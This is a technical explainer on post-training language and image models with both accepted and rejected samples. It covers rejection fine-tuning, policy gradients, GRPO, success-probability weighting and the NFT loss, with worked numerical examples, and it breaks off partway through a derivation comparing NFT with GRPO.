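# Training generative models on rejected samples as well as preferred ones: negative-aware supervised losses and preference optimisation

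## Learning from scored samples: the background

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other outputs by sampling from a probability distribution learned from training data. Developers usually train a large language model to imitate existing text, then adjust it in a second phase, called post-training, to favour outputs that people want. In one common form of post-training, the model produces many outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe this loop as one of the central parts of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

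A model can learn from good outputs by imitating them, but bad outputs are harder to use. Some methods discard them and others penalise them. Negative-aware supervised losses, a newer family of methods, extend imitation to the bad outputs by fitting them with a second model, which is defined in terms of the one being trained.

### One question, eight answers

Suppose a language model answers the same maths question eight times. A checker, in this case a short program, compares each final number with the known solution. It accepts two of the answers and rejects six.

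The model is called the *policy*, written π(a | q), and it gives the probability of each answer a to a question q. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Each sampled and scored answer is a *rollout*, and its score is the *reward*, which here is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. A score between 0 and 1 can represent the probability that an answer counts as good, and is then called a *success probability*, r. The *success rate*, r̄, is the average of r over the policy's answers to one question. Two of the eight rollouts here were accepted, so the estimate of r̄ is 2/8, or 0.25.

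Training changes the policy, so the developer keeps a frozen copy of the version that generated the answers, called the *old policy*, π_old. The *likelihood ratio*, R = π(a | q) / π_old(a | q), measures how much training has changed the probability of a given answer. At the first update the two policies are identical, so R equals 1 for every answer and training is *on-policy*. If the developer takes further steps on the same eight answers, training becomes *off-policy*, because the policy being trained now differs from the one that generated them.

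Strictly on-policy training needs a new batch after every step, and generating one is slow. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of training step time. In their own runs, which had shorter answers, the share was 49% to 58%. Developers therefore tend to reuse each batch for several steps.

### Maximum likelihood and policy gradient

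Supervised learning usually treats a set of answers as correct and adjusts the model to raise their average log-probability, a method called *maximum likelihood*. The loss on one answer is −log π(a | q), which is zero if the model gives that answer with certainty and grows as the answer becomes less likely. With enough data, this training makes the model's distribution match the one the answers came from. In *NFT*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare this with the aim of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected reward of the model's own answers.

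Expected reward is the sum over all possible answers of π(a | q) · r(a). The checker is a black box with no slope to follow, but only π depends on the model's parameters, and the slope of π equals π times the slope of log π. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

average over a ~ π of [ r(a) · ∇ log π(a | q) ].

The *policy gradient* method samples an answer from the model, computes the direction in parameter space that raises the answer's log-probability, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward.

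The formula requires answers from the current policy. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that if old answers are used instead, the result is no longer the gradient of expected reward. Multiplying each term by R, which is called importance sampling, corrects the average but adds noise, because R for a whole answer is a product of one ratio per token. If the trained model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability just 1% higher than the old policy did, R is about 21,000. Cao and colleagues note that the variance typically grows exponentially with length, which rules out the exact correction for long answers.

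On-policy gradient estimates are also noisy, and the usual remedy is to replace the reward with an *advantage*, which is the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the expected on-policy gradient unchanged, since ∇ log π averages to zero under π, but it makes the estimate from a few samples less noisy. In the example, accepted answers get an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and rejected ones get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

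*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which computes the average from the group of answers, so it needs no second network to estimate it. GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, here √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. The advantages become +1.73 for each accepted answer and −0.58 for each rejected one. They sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 up to rounding.

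For off-policy steps, GRPO computes a likelihood ratio R for each token and clips it to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. A token stops contributing to the gradient once training has raised its ratio above 1 + ε in an accepted answer or lowered it below 1 − ε in a rejected one.

*DeepSeekMath* also lines up several training methods by a single quantity, the coefficient that multiplies ∇ log π for each answer. On-policy, the eight answers receive these coefficients:

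| Method | Each of the 2 accepted answers | Each of the 6 rejected answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, raw 0/1 reward | 1 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, mean subtracted | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Log-likelihood with a minus sign for rejected answers | 1 | −1 |

The first two rows are identical, so with fresh samples and rewards of 0 and 1, training a model to imitate its own accepted answers is already policy gradient. Adding the rejected answers on-policy gives a less noisy estimate of much the same gradient direction. Off-policy, the equivalence no longer holds, and how a loss treats the rejected answers matters much more.

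### Rejection fine-tuning and what it discards

*Rejection fine-tuning* (RFT) samples several answers per prompt, keeps those that pass a check, and trains on them by maximum likelihood. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues named the method in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). They drew 100 answers to each training question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and dropped those with a wrong result or faulty arithmetic. From the rest they kept one answer for each distinct list of equations. RFT raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy from 35.9% after ordinary supervised training to 41.7%, and to 49.3% with accepted answers pooled from several models.

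Developers can also repeat the method in rounds, drawing new samples from the latest model each time. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) call this version RAFT in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. *DeepSeekMath* found that fresh sampling made little difference early in training but a clear difference later, when the model had moved away from its starting point.

RFT is still widely used. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for physical tasks, places it between two stages of reinforcement learning, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a standard paradigm for training language-model agents. The latter explains that RFT discards failed attempts because a model trained on them as if they were good learns to imitate the errors, but it calls the inability to use them a major limitation.

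In the running example, the filter removes six of the eight answers the developer has paid to generate. In practice, the share removed depends on how hard the questions are. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, sampled eight answers per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. On 3,000 problems from MATH, a set of school competition questions, the checker rejected 8,059 of 24,000 answers, about a third. On 4,000 problems from NuminaMath, it rejected 20,765 of 32,000, nearly two thirds.

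These averages combine prompts with very different pass rates. If each answer passes with probability p, a group of eight contains no accepted answer with probability (1 − p)⁸. That is 10% at p = 0.25, 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. RFT gets no training examples from such a group, so its training set consists mostly of questions that the model can already answer.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the skew towards easier questions in a widely used set of filtered answers to the MATH training questions. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most questions in the original set, but it supplied only 10.5% of the answers kept, and 51.1% of its questions had no answer in the filtered set. The answers came from GPT-3.5 rather than from the model in training, but the skew arises in the same way, because each question gets the same number of tries and a try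 at a harder question is less likely to pass the filter.

Their remedy is to keep sampling on the hard questions. This can work, since a strong 7-billion-parameter model produced at least one correct answer to 90% of the questions in a 500-question test set when sampled more than 100 times on each. But it also wastes more samples. At p = 0.01, an accepted answer takes 100 samples on average, and RFT discards 99 of them.

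On easy questions, models produce too few distinct correct solutions. The largest model that Yuan and colleagues tested, with 33 billion parameters, got an average of 88.7 out of 100 answers right per question, but these contained only 2.78 distinct solutions on average, and RFT did not improve the model.

GRPO also gets no learning signal from a hard prompt when all answers in the group fail, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that with 16 answers per question, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end. The clearest opportunity for a better method is therefore in mixed groups, such as the one with two accepted answers and six rejected, where RFT does not use the contrast between them.

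Training on rejected answers can help or harm a model, depending on the loss, and it is unclear how much it can help. Xiong and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model that averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks. Training it with RFT, which imitates only accepted answers, raised the average to 52.3%. Using GRPO instead, which also learns from rejected answers, raised it to 56.3%, so imitation alone achieved most of the gain. They also found that a plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 improved markedly when they removed the prompts on which every answer was wrong.

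### Why a minus sign is not enough

The simplest way to use the six rejected answers would be to reverse the sign of the supervised loss for them. Training would then minimise −log π(a | q) on accepted answers and +log π(a | q) on rejected ones.

This loss has no lower bound. The logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero, so the model can always reduce the loss by making a rejected answer less likely. Cutting one rejected answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9. Cutting it again to one in a billion lowers the loss by another 6.9, though this makes no difference to anyone using the model. Making both accepted answers ten times less likely raises the loss by only 4.6 in total, so a model can reduce this loss while getting worse at the task.

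RFT does not have this problem because its loss is an average of terms −log π, which are never negative. With two different accepted answers, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half, for an average of log 2, or about 0.69. The gradient is zero at that point, so training can converge.

Liu and colleagues state the failure as a theorem. For a rejected answer with weight −1, the slope of the loss with respect to the answer's probability is 1/π, which is 100 at a probability of 0.01, 10,000 at 0.0001, and infinite in the limit. They call this a gradient explosion, which is true of the gradient with respect to the probability but a little misleading about the network. A language model computes token probabilities from raw scores, and the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus the probability. This slope approaches 1 as the token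 becomes rare but never exceeds it, so each further pass over the data pushes the score down almost as strongly as before. For an accepted token, the slope shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident.

The defect rarely shows when each batch is freshly sampled, because an answer with a probability of one in a million almost never turns up again and so is no longer penalised. A reused batch still contains that answer, and every pass penalises it again. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* on GSM8K, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, sixteen stored answers per question and rewards of +1 and −1. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the model moved away from the policy that had generated the answers. By the end, most of the model's outputs were degenerate.

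Shifting the rewards to fix this gains little. Le Roux and colleagues show that guaranteeing stability generally requires a shift large enough that no reward remains negative. For example, adding 1 to rewards of +1 and −1 gives 2 and 0, so the rejected answers have no weight and the method is again RFT, with a larger step.

GRPO also gives rejected answers negative coefficients, but it remains stable over off-policy steps because its objective contains the likelihood ratio R where the signed loss has a logarithm. The ratio cannot fall below zero, so suppressing an answer can improve the objective by only a finite amount, even before clipping. Le Roux and colleagues and Liu and colleagues stay closer to the signed loss, and taper or flatten the penalty as a rejected answer becomes rare. All of these methods try to make rejected answers less likely. Maximum likelihood instead fits a distribution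 to data, and the six rejected answers are also data, drawn from the distribution of the old policy's failures. Chen and colleagues ask whether supervised learning can use them this way, with a loss that stays bounded and still improves the model that produced them.

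## Turning rewards into weights for good and bad samples

To fit the failures with a supervised loss, we first have to define the distribution they come from. This is easy when a checker returns 0 or 1, because every answer is either a success or a failure. But many scores are graded. An image-rating model might give one picture 21.3 and another 22.8, and neither is plainly a success or a failure. The success probability r covers both cases. An output with r = 0.7 counts 70% towards the good samples and 30% towards the bad ones.

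### The origin of the success probability

We can imagine that each output either succeeds, with probability r, or fails. Improving the policy then becomes an inference problem. The developer works out which outputs the old policy would have produced, given that it succeeded, instead of searching for the policy that earns the most reward.

*Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) applied this kind of reasoning to an older learning rule of Hinton's that does not follow a gradient. It mapped the rule onto expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between inferring hidden quantities and refitting the model to them. It showed that in some circumstances the rule is guaranteed to raise the average return even when it changes the parameters a lot. A policy-gradient step is guaranteed to do so only if it is small enough.

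A related approach, *control as inference*, grew out of control theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it through Todorov, Kappen, Ziebart and Levine, and says its main attraction is that any advance in approximate inference can be turned into a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a binary "optimality" variable to each time step and sets the probability that it equals 1 to exp(reward). This is a valid probability only if no reward is positive. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) meets this condition by subtracting the largest reward before taking the exponential.

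Chen and colleagues cite Levine for their success probability, as do Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *DiffusionNFT*, which applies the method to image models. But both papers drop the exponential and use a number between 0 and 1 directly as the probability. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, call the definition of this probability a design choice. That is clearly true for graded scores, because nobody has measured how likely an image with a score of, say, 21.3 is to be a success. A maths checker, by contrast, establishes whether an answer is right.

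### Splitting the old policy in two

The *positive policy* is the old policy conditioned on success, and the *negative policy* is the old policy conditioned on failure. Bayes' rule gives both:

π₊(a | q) = π_old(a | q) · r(a, q) / r̄

π₋(a | q) = π_old(a | q) · (1 − r(a, q)) / (1 − r̄)

The success rate r̄ has to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Multiplying the first line by r̄ and the second by 1 − r̄, then adding them, gives

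r̄ · π₊ + (1 − r̄) · π₋ = π_old,

because r and 1 − r sum to one for every output. The old policy is therefore a mixture of its successes and its failures.

Suppose a model can produce only three outputs for some prompt:

| | Old policy | r | Positive policy | Negative policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.727 |
| Output B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.273 |
| Output C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.444 | 0 |
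| Expected r | 0.45 | | 0.656 | 0.282 |

The positive policy gives output A a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.45 = 0.222, and the negative policy gives it 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.55 = 0.727. Output C always succeeds, so it never appears among the failures.

Zheng and colleagues let each output contribute to the positive part of the loss with weight r and to the negative part with weight 1 − r, so training does not need to sort the outputs into two sets, which they describe as imaginary. The positive part is weighted maximum likelihood. Since r · π_old equals r̄ · π₊, the average of r · log π over the old policy's outputs is r̄ times the average of log π over the positive policy's outputs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best fit for this part is π₊.

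The mixture identity gives π₊ = (π_old − (1 − r̄)π₋) / r̄, so a model of the failure distribution π₋ determines the success distribution π₊ if π_old and r̄ are known. Chen and colleagues build the NFT loss on this relation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had earlier rewritten the same target in terms of the probability of failure, so that a model could learn from rejected outputs alone. The identity holds only if the success and failure weights sum to one. For a graded score f, Abdolmaleki and colleagues make the success weight proportional to exp(f/η) and the failure weight proportional to exp(−f/η′), with separate temperatures η and η′. These weights do not in general sum to one.

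### How much the positive policy improves on the old one

The expected r under the positive policy is the sum of π_old · r · r / r̄ over all outputs, which is E(r²)/E(r), with both averages taken under the old policy. Subtracting the old policy's expected r gives the gain:

E(r²)/E(r) − E(r) = [E(r²) − E(r)²] / E(r) = Var(r)/E(r).

A variance is never negative, so the positive policy is never worse than the old one, and it is better unless every output has the same r. In the example, E(r²) is 0.295 and the variance is 0.0925, so expected r rises by 0.0925/0.45 = 0.206, from 0.45 to 0.656. By the same algebra, the negative policy's expected r is lower than the old policy's by Var(r)/(1 − E(r)), which is 0.168 here.

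For a 0/1 reward the variance is r̄(1 − r̄), so the gain is 1 − r̄ and the positive policy always succeeds. On the maths question from the previous section, the success rate would rise from 25% to 100% in one step. A real model improves far less, because it learns from eight answers instead of the full distribution, and because changing its parameters for one question affects its answers to others.

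Russo (2026) shows in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the relative gain, Var(r)/E(r)², equals the chi-squared distance between the positive and old policies, which is the variance of π₊/π_old under the old policy. In the example both are 0.457. Russo also proves that, of all the policies within that distance, the positive policy gives the largest first-order improvement. The equality lets a developer estimate the gain by comparing the two models' probabilities on successful rollouts that are already labelled, without sampling or scoring new ones.

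Chi-squared distance heavily penalises giving high probability to outputs that used to be rare, which limits how far the policy moves in one step. Since r is at most 1, no output can become more than 1/r̄ times as likely as before. Sometimes the step barely improves the policy. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the old policy picks each half the time. The positive policy picks the better option 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always picking it would give 0.505, so the step closes 1% of the gap. The same problem occurs with graded scores if the conversion to r puts every output close to 0.5.

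In an unpredictable environment, some of an agent's runs succeed only through luck, and Russo notes that imitation can copy the actions but cannot recreate the luck. Even so, imitating the successful actions exactly cannot lower the success rate. Text generation avoids this complication because choosing a token only appends it to the text.

### Linear and exponential weights

Weighting outputs by r is not the only way to favour high scores. Many methods maximise the expected score s minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy:

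E_π[s] − T · KL(π ‖ π_old).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_old) under the new policy, and T sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π_T(a | q) = π_old(a | q) · exp(s(a, q)/T) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(s/T) under the old policy. To see why, substitute π_T into the objective, which becomes T · log Z − T · KL(π ‖ π_T). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_T. DPO aims at a policy of this form too.

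Applied to the three-output example, with r as the score, the two kinds of weight give these policies:

| Weights | A | B | C | Expected r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (old policy) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.450 |
| Linear, r | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.656 |
| Exponential, T = 1 | 0.370 | 0.300 | 0.330 | 0.554 |
| Exponential, T = 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.268 | 0.486 | 0.669 |
| Exponential, T = 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.105 | 0.855 | 0.916 |

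With a binary reward, exponential weighting agrees with linear weighting as T goes to zero. Exponential weighting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/T), so a success rate of 0.25 becomes 0.475 at T = 1, 0.980 at T = 0.2, and 1 in the limit. Both methods leave the relative probabilities of accepted answers unchanged. With graded scores, the two methods no longer agree as T goes to zero, because exponential weighting keeps only the top-scoring outputs, while linear weighting still gives some probability to every output with r above zero.

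Linear weighting is also equivalent to exponential weighting with log r as the score and T = 1, since exp(log r) = r. Going from r = 0.01 to 0.02 therefore increases the score as much as going from 0.5 to 1, and an output with r = 0 gets zero weight.

The relative weight of two outputs depends on the difference between their scores under exponential weighting, and on the ratio of their scores under linear weighting. For scores of 0.2 and 0.4, linear weighting favours the second output by a factor of 2. Doubling both scores leaves this factor unchanged but squares the exponential one. Adding 0.4 to both original scores cuts the linear factor to 1.33 but leaves the exponential one unchanged. Linear weighting therefore requires a choice of zero point, which is arbitrary for raw image scores.

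Neither version is always better. Abdolmaleki and colleagues mention earlier work on learning from stored data in which binary weights often worked better, and they use binary weights themselves when the scores are unreliable.

### Repeated steps and diversity

Developers usually repeat the process, with the newly trained model as the next old policy. If each step is exact and every output keeps its r, then k steps multiply the weights together:

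π_k(a | q) ∝ π_0(a | q) · r(a, q)^k.

In the example, expected r rises from 0.45 to 0.656 after one step, 0.819 after two and 0.977 after five. By then output C has 95% of the probability, and output A, which began as the most common, has less than 0.1%.

This is the same as exponential weighting of log r at T = 1/k. Each step keeps the model close only to its immediate predecessor, so the pull towards the original model weakens with every round. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues prove in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that a closely related procedure, repeatedly fitting a policy to its own samples weighted by return, reaches the best attainable return. But the policy with the best return may produce very few different outputs.

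Binary rewards are an exception, because raising 1 or 0 to a power leaves it unchanged. Exact steps after the first therefore change nothing, and a question with ten kinds of correct answer keeps all ten in their original proportions. With graded scores, small differences build up. The ratio of an output with r = 0.95 to one with r = 1 falls to 8% of its starting value after 50 steps, and to 0.6% after 100. This may be acceptable if the gap of 0.05 reflects a real difference in quality, but if it comes from the scoring model's slight bias towards, say, warm colours, training will remove pictures that are just as good. Real training steps are inexact and the scores shift between rounds, so the loss of diversity in a given run has to be measured.

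### Mapping raw scores to success probabilities

Maths answers arrive with an r of 0 or 1, and Chen and colleagues use it as it is, keeping only the questions with both right and wrong answers in the group. Most image scores have no natural range. Zheng and colleagues convert them in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean score of the group, meaning all the outputs for the same prompt.
2. Divide by a positive scale, Z.
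3. Clip the result to between −1 and 1.
4. Halve it and add 0.5.

The formula is r = 0.5 + 0.5 · clip((s − mean)/Z, −1, 1), where Z is unrelated to the normalising constant above. For example, raw scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5, so their deviations are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Dividing the deviations by Z = 4 gives −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so the values of r are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

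Clipping keeps r a probability. Without it, a very high score could push r above 1. The weight 1 − r would then be negative, which would bring back the reversed loss with no lower bound.

Subtracting the mean makes r relative to the group. A picture that scores 6 gets r = 0.625 here, but it would get 0.125 in a group with scores of 6, 8, 10 and 12. If all the scores in a group are equal, every output gets r = 0.5, whether the pictures are all excellent or all useless. The positive, negative and old policies are then identical, so the model learns nothing from the group, just as in GRPO. The gain formula also gives zero gain for any group with no variance, whether or not the rewards are centred.

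Centring also makes the steps smaller. Apart from the effect of clipping, the average r in a group is 0.5, so no output can become more than twice as likely in one exact step. For the maths question with two accepted answers out of eight, centring with Z = 1 gives the accepted answers r = 0.875 and the rejected ones r = 0.375. An exact step then raises the success rate from 0.25 to 0.44 instead of to 1. Three more steps, each centred on the new mean, raise it to 0.68, 0.90 and 0.99.

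Centring also removes the arbitrary zero point. After centring, an output's probability changes by a factor of 1 + (s − mean)/Z, which is close to exp((s − mean)/Z) for small deviations. Centred linear weights therefore behave much like exponential weights with Z as the temperature.

### Choosing the scale, the group size and the mix of rewards

If no score reaches the clipping limits, an exact step raises the average raw score by Var(s)/Z. A smaller scale therefore gives a bigger step, until clipping begins to erase differences. For the scores 2, 4, 6 and 8:

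| Scale Z | r for each output | Average score after one exact step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.463, 0.488, 0.513, 0.538 | 5.13 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 6.25 |
| 2.24 (the group's standard deviation) | 0, 0.276, 0.724, 1 | 6.72 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 7.00 |

At Z = 40 the step is nearly as small as the one in Russo's example. At Z = 1 the mapping is a threshold at the group mean, and the model no longer learns that 8 is better than 6. Russo finds that thresholds can increase the gain but can also lead training away from the real objective. For example, an agent might choose between a plan that always scores 6 and one that scores 10 three times in ten and otherwise 0. If only scores above 8 count as success, training favours the second plan, though its average score is 3.

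Zheng and colleagues suggest the standard deviation of rewards across all prompts as one choice for Z. *SeFi-Image* (2026), a report on a text-to-image model trained with this method, allows either this or the standard deviation within each prompt's group. It clips the normalised reward at a limit A_max before mapping it to 0–1, so the effective scale is A_max times the standard deviation.

The choice of standard deviation matters most for groups whose scores barely differ. Dividing by the group's own standard deviation gives scores of 5.00, 5.02, 5.04 and 5.06 the same r values as 2, 4, 6 and 8, even if the differences are only noise. Dividing by a global standard deviation keeps the first group's r values close to 0.5, where they have little effect. *SeFi-Image* handles the problem separately, by discarding groups whose scores have a small range or standard deviation. A global standard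 deviation seems the safer default, unless some prompts have much wider score ranges than others for reasons unrelated to quality.

The scale Z also affects how often clipping happens. If the scores in a group are normally distributed and Z equals their standard deviation, about 32% of outputs are clipped. Some clipping is useful because it stops a single extreme score from dominating, but that score still distorts the group mean. Changing the 8 in the example to 40 raises the mean to 13, and at Z = 4 the other three outputs all get r = 0. Uneven clipping can also move the average r away from 0.5, so a loss that uses r̄ should take the average of the mapped values.

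Larger groups estimate the mean more accurately. The error is about one standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, or 29% of a standard deviation for 12 outputs and 20% for 24. They are also more likely to contain a success on a hard prompt. But for a fixed budget, larger groups mean fewer prompts, and published choices vary:

| | Prompts per round | Outputs per prompt | Total |
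| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues (maths) | 512 | 16 | 8,192 |
| Zheng and colleagues (images) | 48 | 24 | 1,152 |
| *SeFi-Image* (images) | 400 | 12 | 4,800 |

A developer may also want to train on several rewards at once, since a model trained on one reward can do poorly on others. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model only on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right colours and positions, it scored 0.98 on GenEval but 0.36 on a test of rendering written text. A model trained in stages on a mixture of rewards scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on the text test.

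They gave all rewards equal weight, after dividing one of them, PickScore, by 26 to bring it roughly into the range 0 to 1. Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence, because centring removes each reward's average and leaves only its variation within a group. If one reward typically varies by 0.02 and another by 0.3, the second largely determines which images count as good. Standardising each reward before adding them would make their influence more even, but would also amplify the noise in any reward that hardly varies.

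A sum also lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another, so a beautiful picture of the wrong object can still outscore an accurate one. *SeFi-Image* tries to prevent this by tagging each prompt with the abilities it tests, such as spatial composition or text rendering, and scoring images on those abilities. Another option, if each reward already has a sensible success probability, is to multiply the probabilities. An image with 0.9 for beauty and 0.1 for accuracy then gets r = 0.09, compared with 0.5 if the two are averaged.

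## The supervised loss for language models and its match with policy gradient

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT; Chen et al., ICLR 2026) uses the mixture identity to fit both accepted and rejected answers with the same network.

### A model of the failures

Solving the mixture identity for the negative policy gives

π₋(a | q) = [π_old(a | q) − r̄ · π₊(a | q)] / (1 − r̄).

The network in training, π, is meant to approximate the positive policy π₊. Putting π in its place gives the *implicit negative policy*:

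π_neg(a | q) = [π_old(a | q) − r̄ · π(a | q)] / (1 − r̄).

This model, π_neg, has no parameters of its own. Its values sum to one over all answers because those of π_old and π do. For each answer, π_neg moves in the opposite direction to π. At r̄ = 0.25, raising π for an answer by 0.01 lowers π_neg for that answer by 0.0033.

NFT fits π_neg to the rejected answers by maximum likelihood, which means minimising −log π_neg. Adding log π_old changes nothing in the gradient, since the old policy is frozen, and it leaves a loss that depends only on the likelihood ratio R = π/π_old:

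loss on a rejected answer = −log[(1 − r̄R) / (1 − r̄)].

In the running example, with two accepted answers out of eight, halving a rejected answer's probability lowers this loss from 0 to −0.154. Reducing it to zero lowers the loss to log(1 − r̄) ≈ −0.288, which is its minimum, whereas the reversed log-likelihood has no lower bound.

The accepted answers contribute −log R. For an answer with success probability r, the full loss is

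L = −r · log R − (1 − r) · log[(1 − r̄R) / (1 − r̄)].

Both terms are zero at the start of training, when R = 1.

The same policy minimises both terms. The average of −log π over the successes is smallest when π equals π₊. The average of −log π_neg over the failures exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence from π₋ to π_neg, which is zero only when the two are equal. If they are equal, the two formulas above imply that π equals π₊. Chen and colleagues state as a theorem that training on the rejected answers alone recovers the positive policy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

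The proof assumes that π_neg is a probability distribution, which requires π to be at most π_old/r̄ for every answer. The loss doesn't enforce this limit on answers that never fail. With 0/1 rewards, the rejected answers therefore constrain the policy less than the theorem suggests. A policy that gives all its probability to one correct answer has the same loss on rejected answers as a policy that divides it between two correct answers. The loss term for accepted answers removes this ambiguity, and the combined loss has its minimum at π₊.

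With graded scores, the minimum of the combined loss can differ from the positive policy. In the three-output example from the previous section, output C always succeeds, so only the accepted term applies to it. The loss is lowest at probabilities of about 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63 for A, B and C, whereas the positive policy assigns them 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44. This minimum gives C so much probability that π_neg(C) becomes negative. Keeping every r slightly below 1 removes the problem, because each output then also has a rejected term, which becomes infinite as π_neg for that output approaches zero.

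### How hard the loss pushes

Differentiating the loss with respect to log π shows how hard training pushes on each answer. The push on an accepted answer is 1, whatever the value of R, as in any maximum-likelihood training. On a rejected answer, the downward push is

r̄R / (1 − r̄R).

| R | Push at r̄ = 0.25 | Push at r̄ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 9 |
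| 1.1 | 0.38 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 | undefined |
| 3.9 | 39 | undefined |

The push fades to zero as R goes to zero, so a rejected answer that has already become rare gets almost no further push, even if a reused batch still contains it. At R = 1, the push is stronger for more surprising failures. On a question that the model usually gets right (r̄ = 0.9), a failure counts nine times as much as a success, while at r̄ = 0.25 it counts a third as much.

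The loss becomes infinite at R = 1/r̄, where the logarithm's argument reaches zero. There r̄ · π equals π_old, which would mean that this answer was always correct when the old policy gave it, even though it failed in the data. This limit on R is 4 at r̄ = 0.25 but only 1.11 at r̄ = 0.9, and it is 1.07 in a group of sixteen answers with one failure. Sampling error in r̄ also shifts the limit. If the true success rate is 0.8 but the group's is 0.9, the limit falls from 1.25 to 1.11.

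### The algorithm

A naive implementation would soon hit that limit, and the practical algorithm differs from the loss above in several ways. One round of it runs as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the old policy, check them, and store the probability that the old policy gave to each token.
2. Set r̄ for each question to the average score of its answers. Drop the question if r̄ is 0 or 1.
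3. Copy the old policy and start training the copy on the stored answers, one mini-batch at a time.
4. For each token, compute R_t, the trained model's probability of that token, given the text before it, divided by the stored one.
5. In a rejected answer, replace R_t with (1 − r̄R_t) / (1 − r̄), and raise the result to a minimum value c if it is lower.
6. Add up the logarithms over all tokens, multiply by a prompt weight ω that depends on r̄, and take a gradient step to increase the total.
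7. After the last mini-batch, make the trained model the next old policy.

Chen and colleagues ran 320 such rounds of 16 gradient steps each. They counted answers that exceeded the length limit as rejected. Because the old policy's probabilities are stored, training keeps only one model in memory.

Besides removing groups without any contrast, the filter in step 2 protects the formula, which divides by zero at r̄ = 1.

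Step 4 uses a separate ratio for each token because Chen and colleagues found the ratio for a whole answer too noisy and numerically unstable.

The minimum c in step 5 keeps the logarithm's argument positive. An ordinary minimum would have an unwelcome side effect, because a function that is flat below c has no gradient there. The tokens that had risen most in rejected answers would then escape any correction. NFT uses a *straight-through* gradient instead: the program computes the loss with the value c but passes the gradient back as if it had not replaced anything. The push on such a token becomes

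r̄R_t / [(1 − r̄) · c].

This grows in proportion to R_t and never becomes infinite. The default is c = 1, which worked better than values near zero. The replacement value drops below 1 as soon as R_t exceeds 1, so the default applies to every rejected token whose probability has gone up. At r̄ = 0.9 and R_t = 1.1, the default cuts the push from 99 to 9.9.

### Equality with GRPO at the first step

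At the first gradient step of a round, every ratio is 1. For an answer with success probability r, the accepted term then pushes up with strength r, and the rejected term pushes down with strength (1 − r) · r̄/(1 − r̄). The net coefficient on ∇ log π, before the prompt weight, is

r − (1 − r) · r̄/(1 − r̄) = (r − r̄) / (1 − r̄).

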